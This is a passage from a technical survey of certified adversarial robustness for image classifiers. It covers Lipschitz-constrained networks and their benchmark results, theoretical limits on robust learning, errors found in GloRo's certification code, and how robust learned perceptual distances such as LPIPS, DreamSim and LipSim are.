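A hinge loss, max(0, m − M), instead pushes with full strength up to the target and then stops. For m = 0.2 the three compare as follows:

| Margin | Hinge loss | Handicap, t = 0.05 | Handicap, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (not certified at ε) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 (certified at ε) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 (certified far beyond ε) | 0 | almost 0 | 0.31 |

At a high temperature, the loss keeps pushing certified images almost as hard as the others. This fits Brau and colleagues' observation that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy. Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing the scores by t has the same effect as changing the network's Lipschitz constant to 1/t. Their method, LiST, adjusts the constant after each pass through the training data until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. In one experiment,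 the two matched best at a constant of about 32.

GloRo (globally robust networks, 2021) adds an abstention class to the ordinary ones. The abstention score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε, so it beats the predicted class exactly when the image has no certificate at ε. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including abstention. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so even for a certified image, training keeps widening the correct class's lead over abstention, though with decreasing force. GloRo doesn't fix L at 1, but training also lowers L because a larger L raises the abstention score. Brau and colleagues report that a later formal verification project found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code, so its certificates weren't always valid.

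EMMA, a 2023 refinement, adapts the handicap to each image's current runner-up class, so training doesn't require the full radius against classes that aren't close competitors. But images that are already certified still receive some push from the cross-entropy. The logit-annealing loss, introduced with BRO in 2025, weakens that push once an image's margin is comfortably above the target, which leaves more of the network's limited slope for images that aren't yet certified.

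## How much Lipschitz-constrained networks certify, and at what cost in accuracy

Between 2021 and 2026, Lipschitz-constrained networks gained more than ten percentage points in both clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. ImageNet remains much harder. The largest of these networks has two billion weights and certifies about 41% of the ImageNet test images, at a radius where a perturbation spread evenly over the image would change each pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

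### Benchmark results

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier designs on CIFAR-10. The last three columns of this selection give certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii:

| Network | Year | Weights | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
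| SLL | 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRO | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO, generated images | 2025 | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 2026 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The last two networks were also trained on images from a diffusion model. Among the other networks, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is 13 points below LipNeXt's. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison classifies 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, about seven points more than even the network in the last row.

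On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. The table sets them beside LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz-constrained network, and two smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5:

| System | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, trained for 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| LiResNet, trained for 1 | 18.8% | – | 14.2% |
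| LipNeXt, trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 57% | – | 37% |
| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser (Sun and colleagues) | 74.4% | at least 64.4% | 52.4% |

The figure marked "at least" is a lower bound because it comes from a certificate at radius 0.5, which also holds at the smaller radius of 36/255. At radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, and even the 2019 version of smoothing certifies considerably more. The best ordinary ImageNet network reaches 91.0% clean accuracy, 34 percentage points more than the better LipNeXt model.

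The gap between Lipschitz-constrained networks and smoothing is smaller on CIFAR-10. Using smoothing, Salman and colleagues certified 73% of images at a radius of 0.25, or 81% with extra data. LipNeXt certifies 58.8%, or 68.6% with extra data, at a slightly larger radius of 72/255 (about 0.28).

Lipschitz certificates remain much faster to compute than smoothing certificates, and this speed matters most for large outputs. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz-constrained networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They report certifying 1024-by-1024 images in under 0.1 seconds, and say their method is about 600 times as fast as smoothing for comparable certificates.

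### What the radii cover

Image files store brightness in whole steps, so an ℓ2 radius limits how many values an attacker can change. Changing k values by one step each has an ℓ2 size of √k/255. A radius of 36/255 therefore covers one-step changes to at most 1,296 values, which is 42% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1% of those in an ImageNet image. A radius of 1 covers one-step changes to up to 65,025 values, or 43% of those in an ImageNet image.

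So neither ImageNet certificate covers an attack that changes every value by one step. On CIFAR-10, 108/255 covers a one-step change to every value but falls just short of covering a two-step change, while the usual ℓ∞ limit allows eight steps.

### How the loss sets the trade-off

The Lipschitz constraint itself need not reduce accuracy, because rescaling a network's scores can make it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. Béthune and colleagues used this observation in 2022 to argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit any labelling of the training images if images with different labels are some distance apart. On this view, accuracy falls because the training loss rewards large margins.

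Chiron and colleagues trained a constrained version of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, with several fixed values of L. On CIFAR-10 they measured:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
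| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 93.0% | 0.3% | – |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 87.0% | 61.9% | – |

As L increases from 4, clean accuracy rises and certified accuracy falls. This trade-off doesn't extend down to L = 1, which is worse than L = 4 on all three measures. This is probably because a small L acts like a high temperature in the loss, so training keeps widening the margins of images that are already certified.

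At L = 128, about a third of the images survived AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5, but under 1% had a certificate even at a radius of 36/255. Many of the images that survived are probably robust at 36/255 too, so the certificate is very loose here. The adversarially trained network was more accurate under attack than any constrained network, and its clean accuracy was about the same as that of the constrained network with L = 32. In this comparison, getting certificates meant giving up some measured robustness as well as accuracy.

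Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested more directly whether the architecture limits accuracy. They designed one 1-Lipschitz architecture and trained it with different losses. It reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 with another. The architecture can therefore generalise about as well as an ordinary network of similar design, but they found no loss that gave both results.

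### Whether the classes lie far enough apart

If images of different classes were almost identical, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that such a classifier exists whenever the classes lie far enough apart. For two classes at least 2r apart, one can use the score

f(x) = ( distance to the nearest negative image − distance to the nearest positive image ) / 2r

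Each distance changes by no more than x moves, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At a positive image, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. It therefore can't become negative until the image has moved by r. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the negative images.

CIFAR-10 seems to allow much larger certified radii than the usual 36/255. The distances that Huster and colleagues measured would allow a radius of 2.29 for 95% of its images, which is 16 times as large.

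The theorem applies only if the separation holds for every image that could occur. A finite dataset can't establish this, because images of different classes might well lie closer together outside it. Still, people recognise objects despite changes much larger than 36/255, which Prach and Lampert take as evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists. The CIFAR-10 distances give no strong reason to doubt that such a classifier exists.

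Finding that classifier is the harder problem, because the score f uses the distance to every possible image of each class, while a learner has only the training images. An existence theorem does not bound how many parameters or examples are needed to learn the classifier.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes far more parameters than fitting them at all. The argument runs roughly as follows, for n training inputs in d dimensions, scaled to a length of about 1:

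1. In many dimensions, an L-Lipschitz function hardly varies over typical inputs. For most of them it stays within about L/√d of its average.
2. A function that varies so little is unlikely to match the random part of the labels by luck. The chance falls like exp(−c·nd/L²), where c depends on how much of the noise it has to fit.
3. A network with p parameters offers roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. One of them can succeed only if p is at least of the order of nd/L².

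Rearranging gives, up to constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit n labels without any limit on L, but keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters.

This theorem concerns functions that predict a number. A classifier's final answer jumps from one class to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) therefore uses class stability, a measure based on the distance to the decision boundary. If a classifier answers −1 or 1, it is 2/r-Lipschitz on any set where inputs with different answers are at least r apart. A standard theorem extends the classifier from that set to a function on all inputs with the same constant. This lets the paper extend the argument for large networks to classification.

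For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, nd is about 150 million, and the larger LipNeXt models have more parameters than that. For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, nd is about 190 billion, nearly a hundred times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt. These comparisons are very rough, because the theorem leaves out constants and photographs probably vary in far fewer than d independent ways.

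The experiments partly fit this picture. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of network size on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. Widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplies the number of weights by 16, raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048 channels, going from 32 to 128 layers raised certified accuracy from 26.2% to 26.8%.

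Widening the network adds about 1.8 points of certified accuracy each time the number of weights doubles. If that rate held on the full dataset, LipNeXt would need about 17 more doublings to reach the 52.4% that smoothing certifies at radius 1, so size alone is unlikely to close the gap. Extra data seems more efficient at the smaller radius, where a BRO network with 86 million weights certified 40.7% after training on generated images. LipNeXt certified 41.2% without those images, but used two billion weights.

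On CIFAR-10, the number of parameters doesn't seem to be what limits certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained an eight-layer fully connected 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 passes through the data, without the usual random crops and flips. It certified almost every training image at a radius of 1 but did much worse on test images at every radius. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised its certified test accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attributed the decline in still larger models to overfitting and added generated images to counter it.

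### How much data robust learning needs

Prach and Lampert constructed a problem that is trivial to classify accurately but takes an enormous number of examples to classify robustly. Each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to 1 or −1. An arbitrary rule assigns a label, also 1 or −1, to every combination of these coordinates. The last coordinate is the label times a tiny number δ.

A classifier that reads the sign of the last coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a perturbation of size δ. A robust classifier therefore has to learn the rule itself. Because the rule is arbitrary, a learner can't infer anything from the examples about combinations they don't include. When d = 23, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can then average more than 50.6% robust accuracy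 over all possible rules, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for every rule.

Photographs don't follow arbitrary rules, so the theorem shows only what can happen. Prach and Lampert looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the 512 strongest of the 3,072 directions, only about 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. The 16 strongest directions contain about 72% of the variance, but a network restricted to them classified only about 43% of test images correctly, despite fitting at least 99% of the training images.

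They then kept those 16 strong directions together with the 2,560 weakest. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on this data, while robust accuracy was only 35%. So ordinary networks can rely on faint patterns that a small perturbation would erase. A robust classifier has to use stronger patterns, which seem to generalise less well from 50,000 images.

Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with the same total computation for each, and found that every doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. More computation on the same data helped much less. At five points per doubling, going from 61.7% to 90% would take nearly six doublings, or about 2.5 million images. The true number would probably be larger, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

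Training on generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-weight LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% and its clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%. This suggests that accuracy and robustness need not trade off at their present levels.

In Chiron and colleagues' experiments with LiST, extra data mainly improved clean accuracy. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images raised clean accuracy from 71.7% to 86.9%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 39.6% to 41.5%, and certified accuracy fell from 37.4% to 25.8%. (Their main comparison gives a certified accuracy of 34.5% for the full dataset, still a fall.) This happened because LiST adjusts L during training, and L rose from 12.9 to 34.7 as the data grew. When they changed the loss to require a larger margin, certified accuracy on the full dataset rose to 63.1% and clean accuracy fell to 76.9%.

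### A stricter limit for the ℓ∞ norm

All these results use the ℓ2 norm. For ℓ∞, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that Lipschitz networks built the usual way cannot represent some very robust classifiers. To keep a layer 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, the absolute values of the weights into each unit must add up to at most 1, so every unit computes something like an average of its inputs.

One simple task is to find the majority value among d inputs that are each 0 or 1, with d odd. The median gives the right answer until some input has moved by 0.5. The average also gives the right answer, but in the closest votes it is only 1/(2d) from one half, so moving every input by that amount brings it to the decision boundary. With d about 3,072, that is a change of 0.04/255 per input, compared with 127.5/255 for the median.

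Zhang and colleagues proved that adding layers doesn't help if the activation acts on each value separately, as ReLU does. Sorting avoids the problem, since a sorted list contains the median. The ℓ2 benchmarks can't test the limit on separate activations, but it suggests that an ℓ∞ version of these networks would need different building blocks as well as more data.

### When the software gives a false certificate

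A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is flawed. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published code for GloRo.

GloRo estimates spectral norms with the power method, which errs on the low side. Gram iteration, which errs on the safe side, multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, repeats this with the result, and derives a bound from the size of the entries. For a matrix that doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged, the true norm is 2. Starting the power method from (1, 1) gives:

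| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If the estimates of each layer's Lipschitz constant in a 50-layer network are all 1% too low, their product is 39% too low and the certified radius is 65% too large.

GloRo's code also rescaled the vector incorrectly between steps, which made the computed constant far too small for layers with small weights. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which barely changes the network's behaviour. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, out of 10,000 in the test set, so the true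 figure is at most about 13%.

Another mistake made the code certify an image at any radius if all classes had the same score. This contradicts the definition in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced GloRo and always puts an image on the decision boundary in the abstention class. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an image with all scores equal to zero, and Tobler and colleagues found such images for networks trained on three benchmarks. In the remaining flaw, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero when the weights were extremely small, which made every certified radius infinite.

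Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. It uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and whenever it rounds a number it adds an allowance for the error. The corrections hardly changed the results on normally trained networks: certified accuracy was lower than with GloRo's code by 0.01 points on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. The flaws are therefore dangerous mainly when someone supplies a manipulated network or image, which is a realistic worry for a security tool.

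Computing the Lipschitz bounds on a laptop took the program 20 minutes for the Fashion MNIST network and hours for the CIFAR-10 one. After that, certifying an image takes about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 57.7% and a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141. That certified accuracy is less than half of what LipNeXt reports at essentially the same radius with generated images.

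## Pixel distance and human similarity judgements

Every certificate so far covers a ball in pixel space, meaning all images within some ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance of the original. Ideally the certificate would cover the images people see as the same picture, but people don't compare images pixel by pixel. On ImageNet, brightening every pixel value by 10/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 10/255 × √150,528, or about 15, and a viewer would hardly notice. Turning a 5-by-5 patch from black to white changes only 75 values and has an ℓ2 norm of √75, or about 8.7, but it can remove a small detail on which the label depends. Any ℓ2 ball large enough to include the harmless change also includes the harmful one.

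Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, and Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give similar examples with edited ImageNet photographs:

| Change to the photograph | ℓ2 size | Effect for a viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch replaced by a pineapple | 19 | A different object |
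| Random noise on the same photograph | 19 | Almost none |
| Tennis ball removed, strawberry left | 23.2 | A different main object |
| Faint change to the same photograph | 24.3 | Almost none |

Certified radii on ImageNet are still too small for this conflict to matter much. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.7, and few certificates extend beyond 3. At these radii, the main problem is that the ball excludes most harmless changes, including a slight change in brightness. Classifiers of handwritten digits withstand much larger perturbations, and at those sizes the ball includes harmful changes.

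### Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance

A classifier is too sensitive if its output changes when people see no relevant difference between two images, as with an ordinary adversarial perturbation. It can also be too invariant, giving the same output for two images in which people see different objects.

Standard networks make both errors. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet network that can run backwards, because its output contains as many numbers as the image. Only 1,000 of those numbers are class scores, and the rest don't affect the prediction. The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first. The network was about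 as accurate as a standard ResNet-18, and a gradient-based search produced images with the same mismatch for an ordinary 152-layer network.

They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to separate the classes but not for using all of it. As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, while the main network learns to make that prediction impossible.

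Those images can lie any distance from the original. Excessive invariance can also occur inside a certified ball, where the certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people assign image x to a different class. If a classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a radius larger than ε*(x), it must be wrong about at least one image in that ball. If the radius is smaller, the classifier may still give a different answer after harmless changes that fall outside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that when the distance doesn't match human judgement, no choice of radius prevents both errors. Since ε* also varies between images, a single radius for a whole dataset may be too large for some images and too small for others.

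### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, whose images consist mostly of pixels close to black or white. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same solid grey, so no classifier can be robust for more than one class. Researchers have nevertheless reported robust defences at limits of 0.3 and even 0.4.

Their attack doesn't use the classifier at all:

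1. Take training images of other digits and slightly rotate, shift, shear and resize them.
2. Select one that lies close to the original image.
3. Move the original towards it as far as the limit allows.

A second version limits the number of changed pixels and discards changes that are unnecessary for producing the new digit. Its successful images differed from the originals in an average of about 26 of 784 pixels.

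Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the viewers chose the same new digit. This happened for 55 of 100 images when the attack limited the number of changed pixels, 21 of 100 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and 37 of 100 at 0.4. Editing by hand was more effective and changed the label of 88% of 50 images at 0.4.

One of the tested classifiers had a certified accuracy of 87% for perturbations of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited images. These figures are consistent with the classifier keeping its answer while people changed theirs. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer, which is wrong for images that people now label differently.

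The other classifiers had no certificates. The table gives their agreement with people on the images that people had relabelled:

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, a model of each digit class | 47% | 0% | 8% |

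The ℓ∞ columns are based on only 21 and 37 images. The result also depends on which undefended network is used for comparison. In the 2019 experiments, one such network agreed with people on none of the images relabelled at 0.3, so it did no better than the robust networks.

Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from networks with the same architecture, which they trained against ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger limits agreed less with people on the relabelled images, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. Training also made networks excessively invariant to changes larger than the training limit, without making them robust at that size. A network trained at 0.2 had 0% accuracy under a PGD attack at 0.4, but was more likely than an undefended network to miss a real change of digit at 0.3 or above.

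Enlarging a certified radius can therefore make a classifier worse by human standards. It is less clear how large the radius must be before this happens on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and another example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Both changes are much larger than those that defences usually aim to resist.

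### Why test accuracy hides the problem

A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white illustrates how this happens. MNIST pixels are mostly near 0 or 1, so a change of less than 0.5 rarely affects the rounded image, and the classifier is very robust. But if someone turns an image of a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes of brightness 0.4, people can see the strokes, but the rounding erases them. The test set contains no such faint strokes, so accuracy on it stays high.

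Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the general pattern with a small model. The true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always 1/2 or −1/2. Another feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the world at large. But in the dataset, x₂ nearly always has the same sign as the label, because the people who collected the data left out unusual cases. A classifier that uses only x₂ is accurate on the dataset and withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.99. But a change slightly above 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁, and therefore the true label, without changing the classifier's answer. Training for a large radius favours x₂ because it is the more robust feature. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a feature like x₂ for the digit 8.

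Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data makes such shortcuts less reliable. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

### Learning a distance from human judgements

A better distance would allow a better perturbation set, though a perfect distance may be out of reach. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a distance places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, it is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one stored example per class would be enough to classify any new image, since the nearest example would always be of the same class. A defender needs much less, only a distance that is right for modest changes to one photograph. It doesn't have to meet the theorem's condition, under which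 a goldfinch seen from behind must be closer to every other goldfinch than to any similar finch.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared images by the internal activations of a trained network. Their distance, LPIPS, feeds both images through the network and adds up the weighted differences at several layers:

d(x, x′) = Σ over layers l of the average over positions of ‖ wₗ ⊙ (aₗ(x) − aₗ(x′)) ‖²

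Here aₗ is the list of activations at one position in layer l, rescaled to length 1, and ⊙ multiplies each entry by its weight from wₗ. The weights come from human judgements in BAPPS, a dataset of 64 by 64 pixel patches with hundreds of kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise, shifts, compression and the errors of image-processing networks.

BAPPS has two tasks. In the two-alternative task, people see a reference patch and two distorted versions and choose the version closer to the reference. Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 of these judgements. The choices are partly subjective, because a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a just-noticeable-difference task, in which people see a reference and a distorted patch for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and decide whether they are the same. A good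 distance should be smallest for the pairs people most often confuse.

Network activations matched these judgements far better than pixel distance and older formulas did, even when the network had learned without human labels. Networks with random weights did much worse, so the agreement depends on training. However, some of the agreement may not require a deep network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes a method that uses no training data and came within 5.8% of LPIPS on one group of distortions in the just-noticeable-difference task.

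Researchers still use BAPPS. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of one architecture with different mixtures of two goals, predicting the label and modelling the images themselves. Networks trained on mixtures matched people's judgements better than those trained on either goal alone, on BAPPS and on five other benchmarks. The researchers put the highest achievable score on the two-alternative task at 83%, because people don't always agree with one another.

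BAPPS patches are too small to test similarity between whole scenes. NIGHTS, a dataset from 2023, uses larger synthetic images that vary in pose, perspective, colour, shape and number of objects. DreamSim is a distance tuned on NIGHTS that joins the outputs of three large networks, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. If f(x) is the joined output for image x, the distance between x and x′ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between f(x) and f(x′). DreamSim agrees with people on about 96% of NIGHTS choices.

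Laidlaw and colleagues used a learned distance, LPIPS, in adversarial training in 2021. Their perturbation set contains every image within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original, so it can include shifts and colour changes as well as small pixel changes. The attack is harder to carry out than ordinary PGD, because returning an image to this set requires a search rather than a limit on each pixel. They reported robustness to several types of attack that weren't used in training.

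### Attacks on the distance itself

A learned distance is itself a neural network, so it has the weakness it was meant to help remove. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, attacked four such distances by perturbing only the reference image, so that the distance would favour the alternative that people had rejected. The table gives agreement with people on NIGHTS, including results for LipSim, their own distance:

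| Distance | No attack | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

DreamSim matches human judgements best on clean images, but a perturbation of size 0.5 lowers its agreement with them below the 50% expected from guessing. In another test on 500 ImageNet images, perturbations of size 1 produced an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from the original. Unperturbed photographs that far apart show clearly different things.

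This undermines a perturbation set based on such a distance. If an invisible change produces a large learned distance, the changed image falls outside the set, and a classifier can meet its training objective or be certified without withstanding that change. An attack on the classifier may well produce such changes by accident, since the classifier and the distance are similar networks. An image of a different object can also fall inside the set if the distance network is too invariant.

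### A distance with a certificate

Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim from 1-Lipschitz SLL layers, followed by a step that gives the output f(x) a length of 1. Dividing by the length could magnify changes in short outputs, so LipSim instead adds a constant to lengthen the outputs and then projects them onto the unit ball, which never magnifies a change. If an output is still shorter than 1, LipSim abstains, though this never happened on NIGHTS.

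For outputs of length 1, the cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line distance, so

d(x, x + δ) = ½ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≤ ½ ‖δ‖²

An image changed by a perturbation of size 0.5 is therefore at most 0.125 from the original, so small pixel changes can't produce large distances. There is no matching lower bound, so a 1-Lipschitz network may still be excessively invariant, giving two visibly different images almost the same output.

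The same constraint yields a certificate for a choice between two alternatives x₀ and x₁. A perturbation of the reference x changes the gap between the two distances by

( f(x + δ) − f(x) ) · ( f(x₁) − f(x₀) )

which is at most ‖δ‖ times ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖. The certified radius is therefore

R = | d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁) | / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

If the two distances are 0.5 and 0.3 and the outputs for the alternatives lie 0.8 apart, R is 0.25. The general margin formula would divide by 2 and certify only 0.1.

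LipSim first learned to imitate DreamSim's outputs on ImageNet images and then trained on NIGHTS with a loss that rewards a large gap. The required gap controls a familiar trade-off:

| Required gap in training | Agreement, no attack | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

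These certified figures are modest for a choice between two images. A rule that always picks the first image would agree with people about half the time, and no perturbation could change its answer, so its certified score would be near 50% at any radius. By that standard, LipSim's certificates are useful at 36/255 but not at 72/255. Measured robustness is much higher, at 72.2% under perturbations nearly five times as large as 108/255.

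Earlier certified distances relied on random noise. One method, center smoothing, runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the centre of a small ball that contains at least half the outputs. Its proof uses the triangle inequality, which most perceptual distances satisfy only approximately. Ghazanfari and colleagues call the resulting bounds excessively loose.

### Adversarially trained distances

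Adversarial training gives better measured results without a certificate. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and from DINO, which learns from images alone. In a method called FARE, the network φ learns to minimise

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖ φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ) ‖²

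The output for the attacked image should thus stay close to the original network's output for the clean image. The training needs no labels or similarity judgements. Agreement with people changed as follows:

| Network | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, ℓ∞ 4/255 | NIGHTS, ℓ2 3 | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
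| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 20.3% |

Making a classifier robust usually lowers its clean accuracy, but here agreement with human judgements on clean images rose. A variant of CLIP trained with ImageNet labels, but not on NIGHTS, reached 91.0% on clean NIGHTS images and 79.7% under ℓ2 attacks of size 3. LipSim, which was trained on NIGHTS, scored 85.6% and 61.8%. Croce and colleagues used one type of attack with 100 steps, so a stronger attack might lower their figures.

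BAPPS remains difficult under attack. Both alternatives are distorted copies of the reference, so their distances from it are probably often similar enough for a small change to reverse which one is closer.

The gain extends to content filters, which compare a new image with labelled ones to detect material unsuitable for work. When attackers tried to disguise unsafe images with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, a filter based on robust CLIP was 75% accurate, while filters based on other distances fell below 40%. On unperturbed images, it was over 90% accurate, close to ordinary CLIP and DreamSim.

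Robust training may also reduce excessive invariance. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and changed it until the network's output for it matched the output for a photograph. With ordinary CLIP the result looked like noise, so the network gives noise and a photograph nearly the same output. The image produced with robust CLIP showed recognisable content from the photograph. This is consistent with the digit experiments, which measured the predicted class under perturbations large enough to change the digit, whereas a perturbation limit of 4/255 rarely changes what people see.

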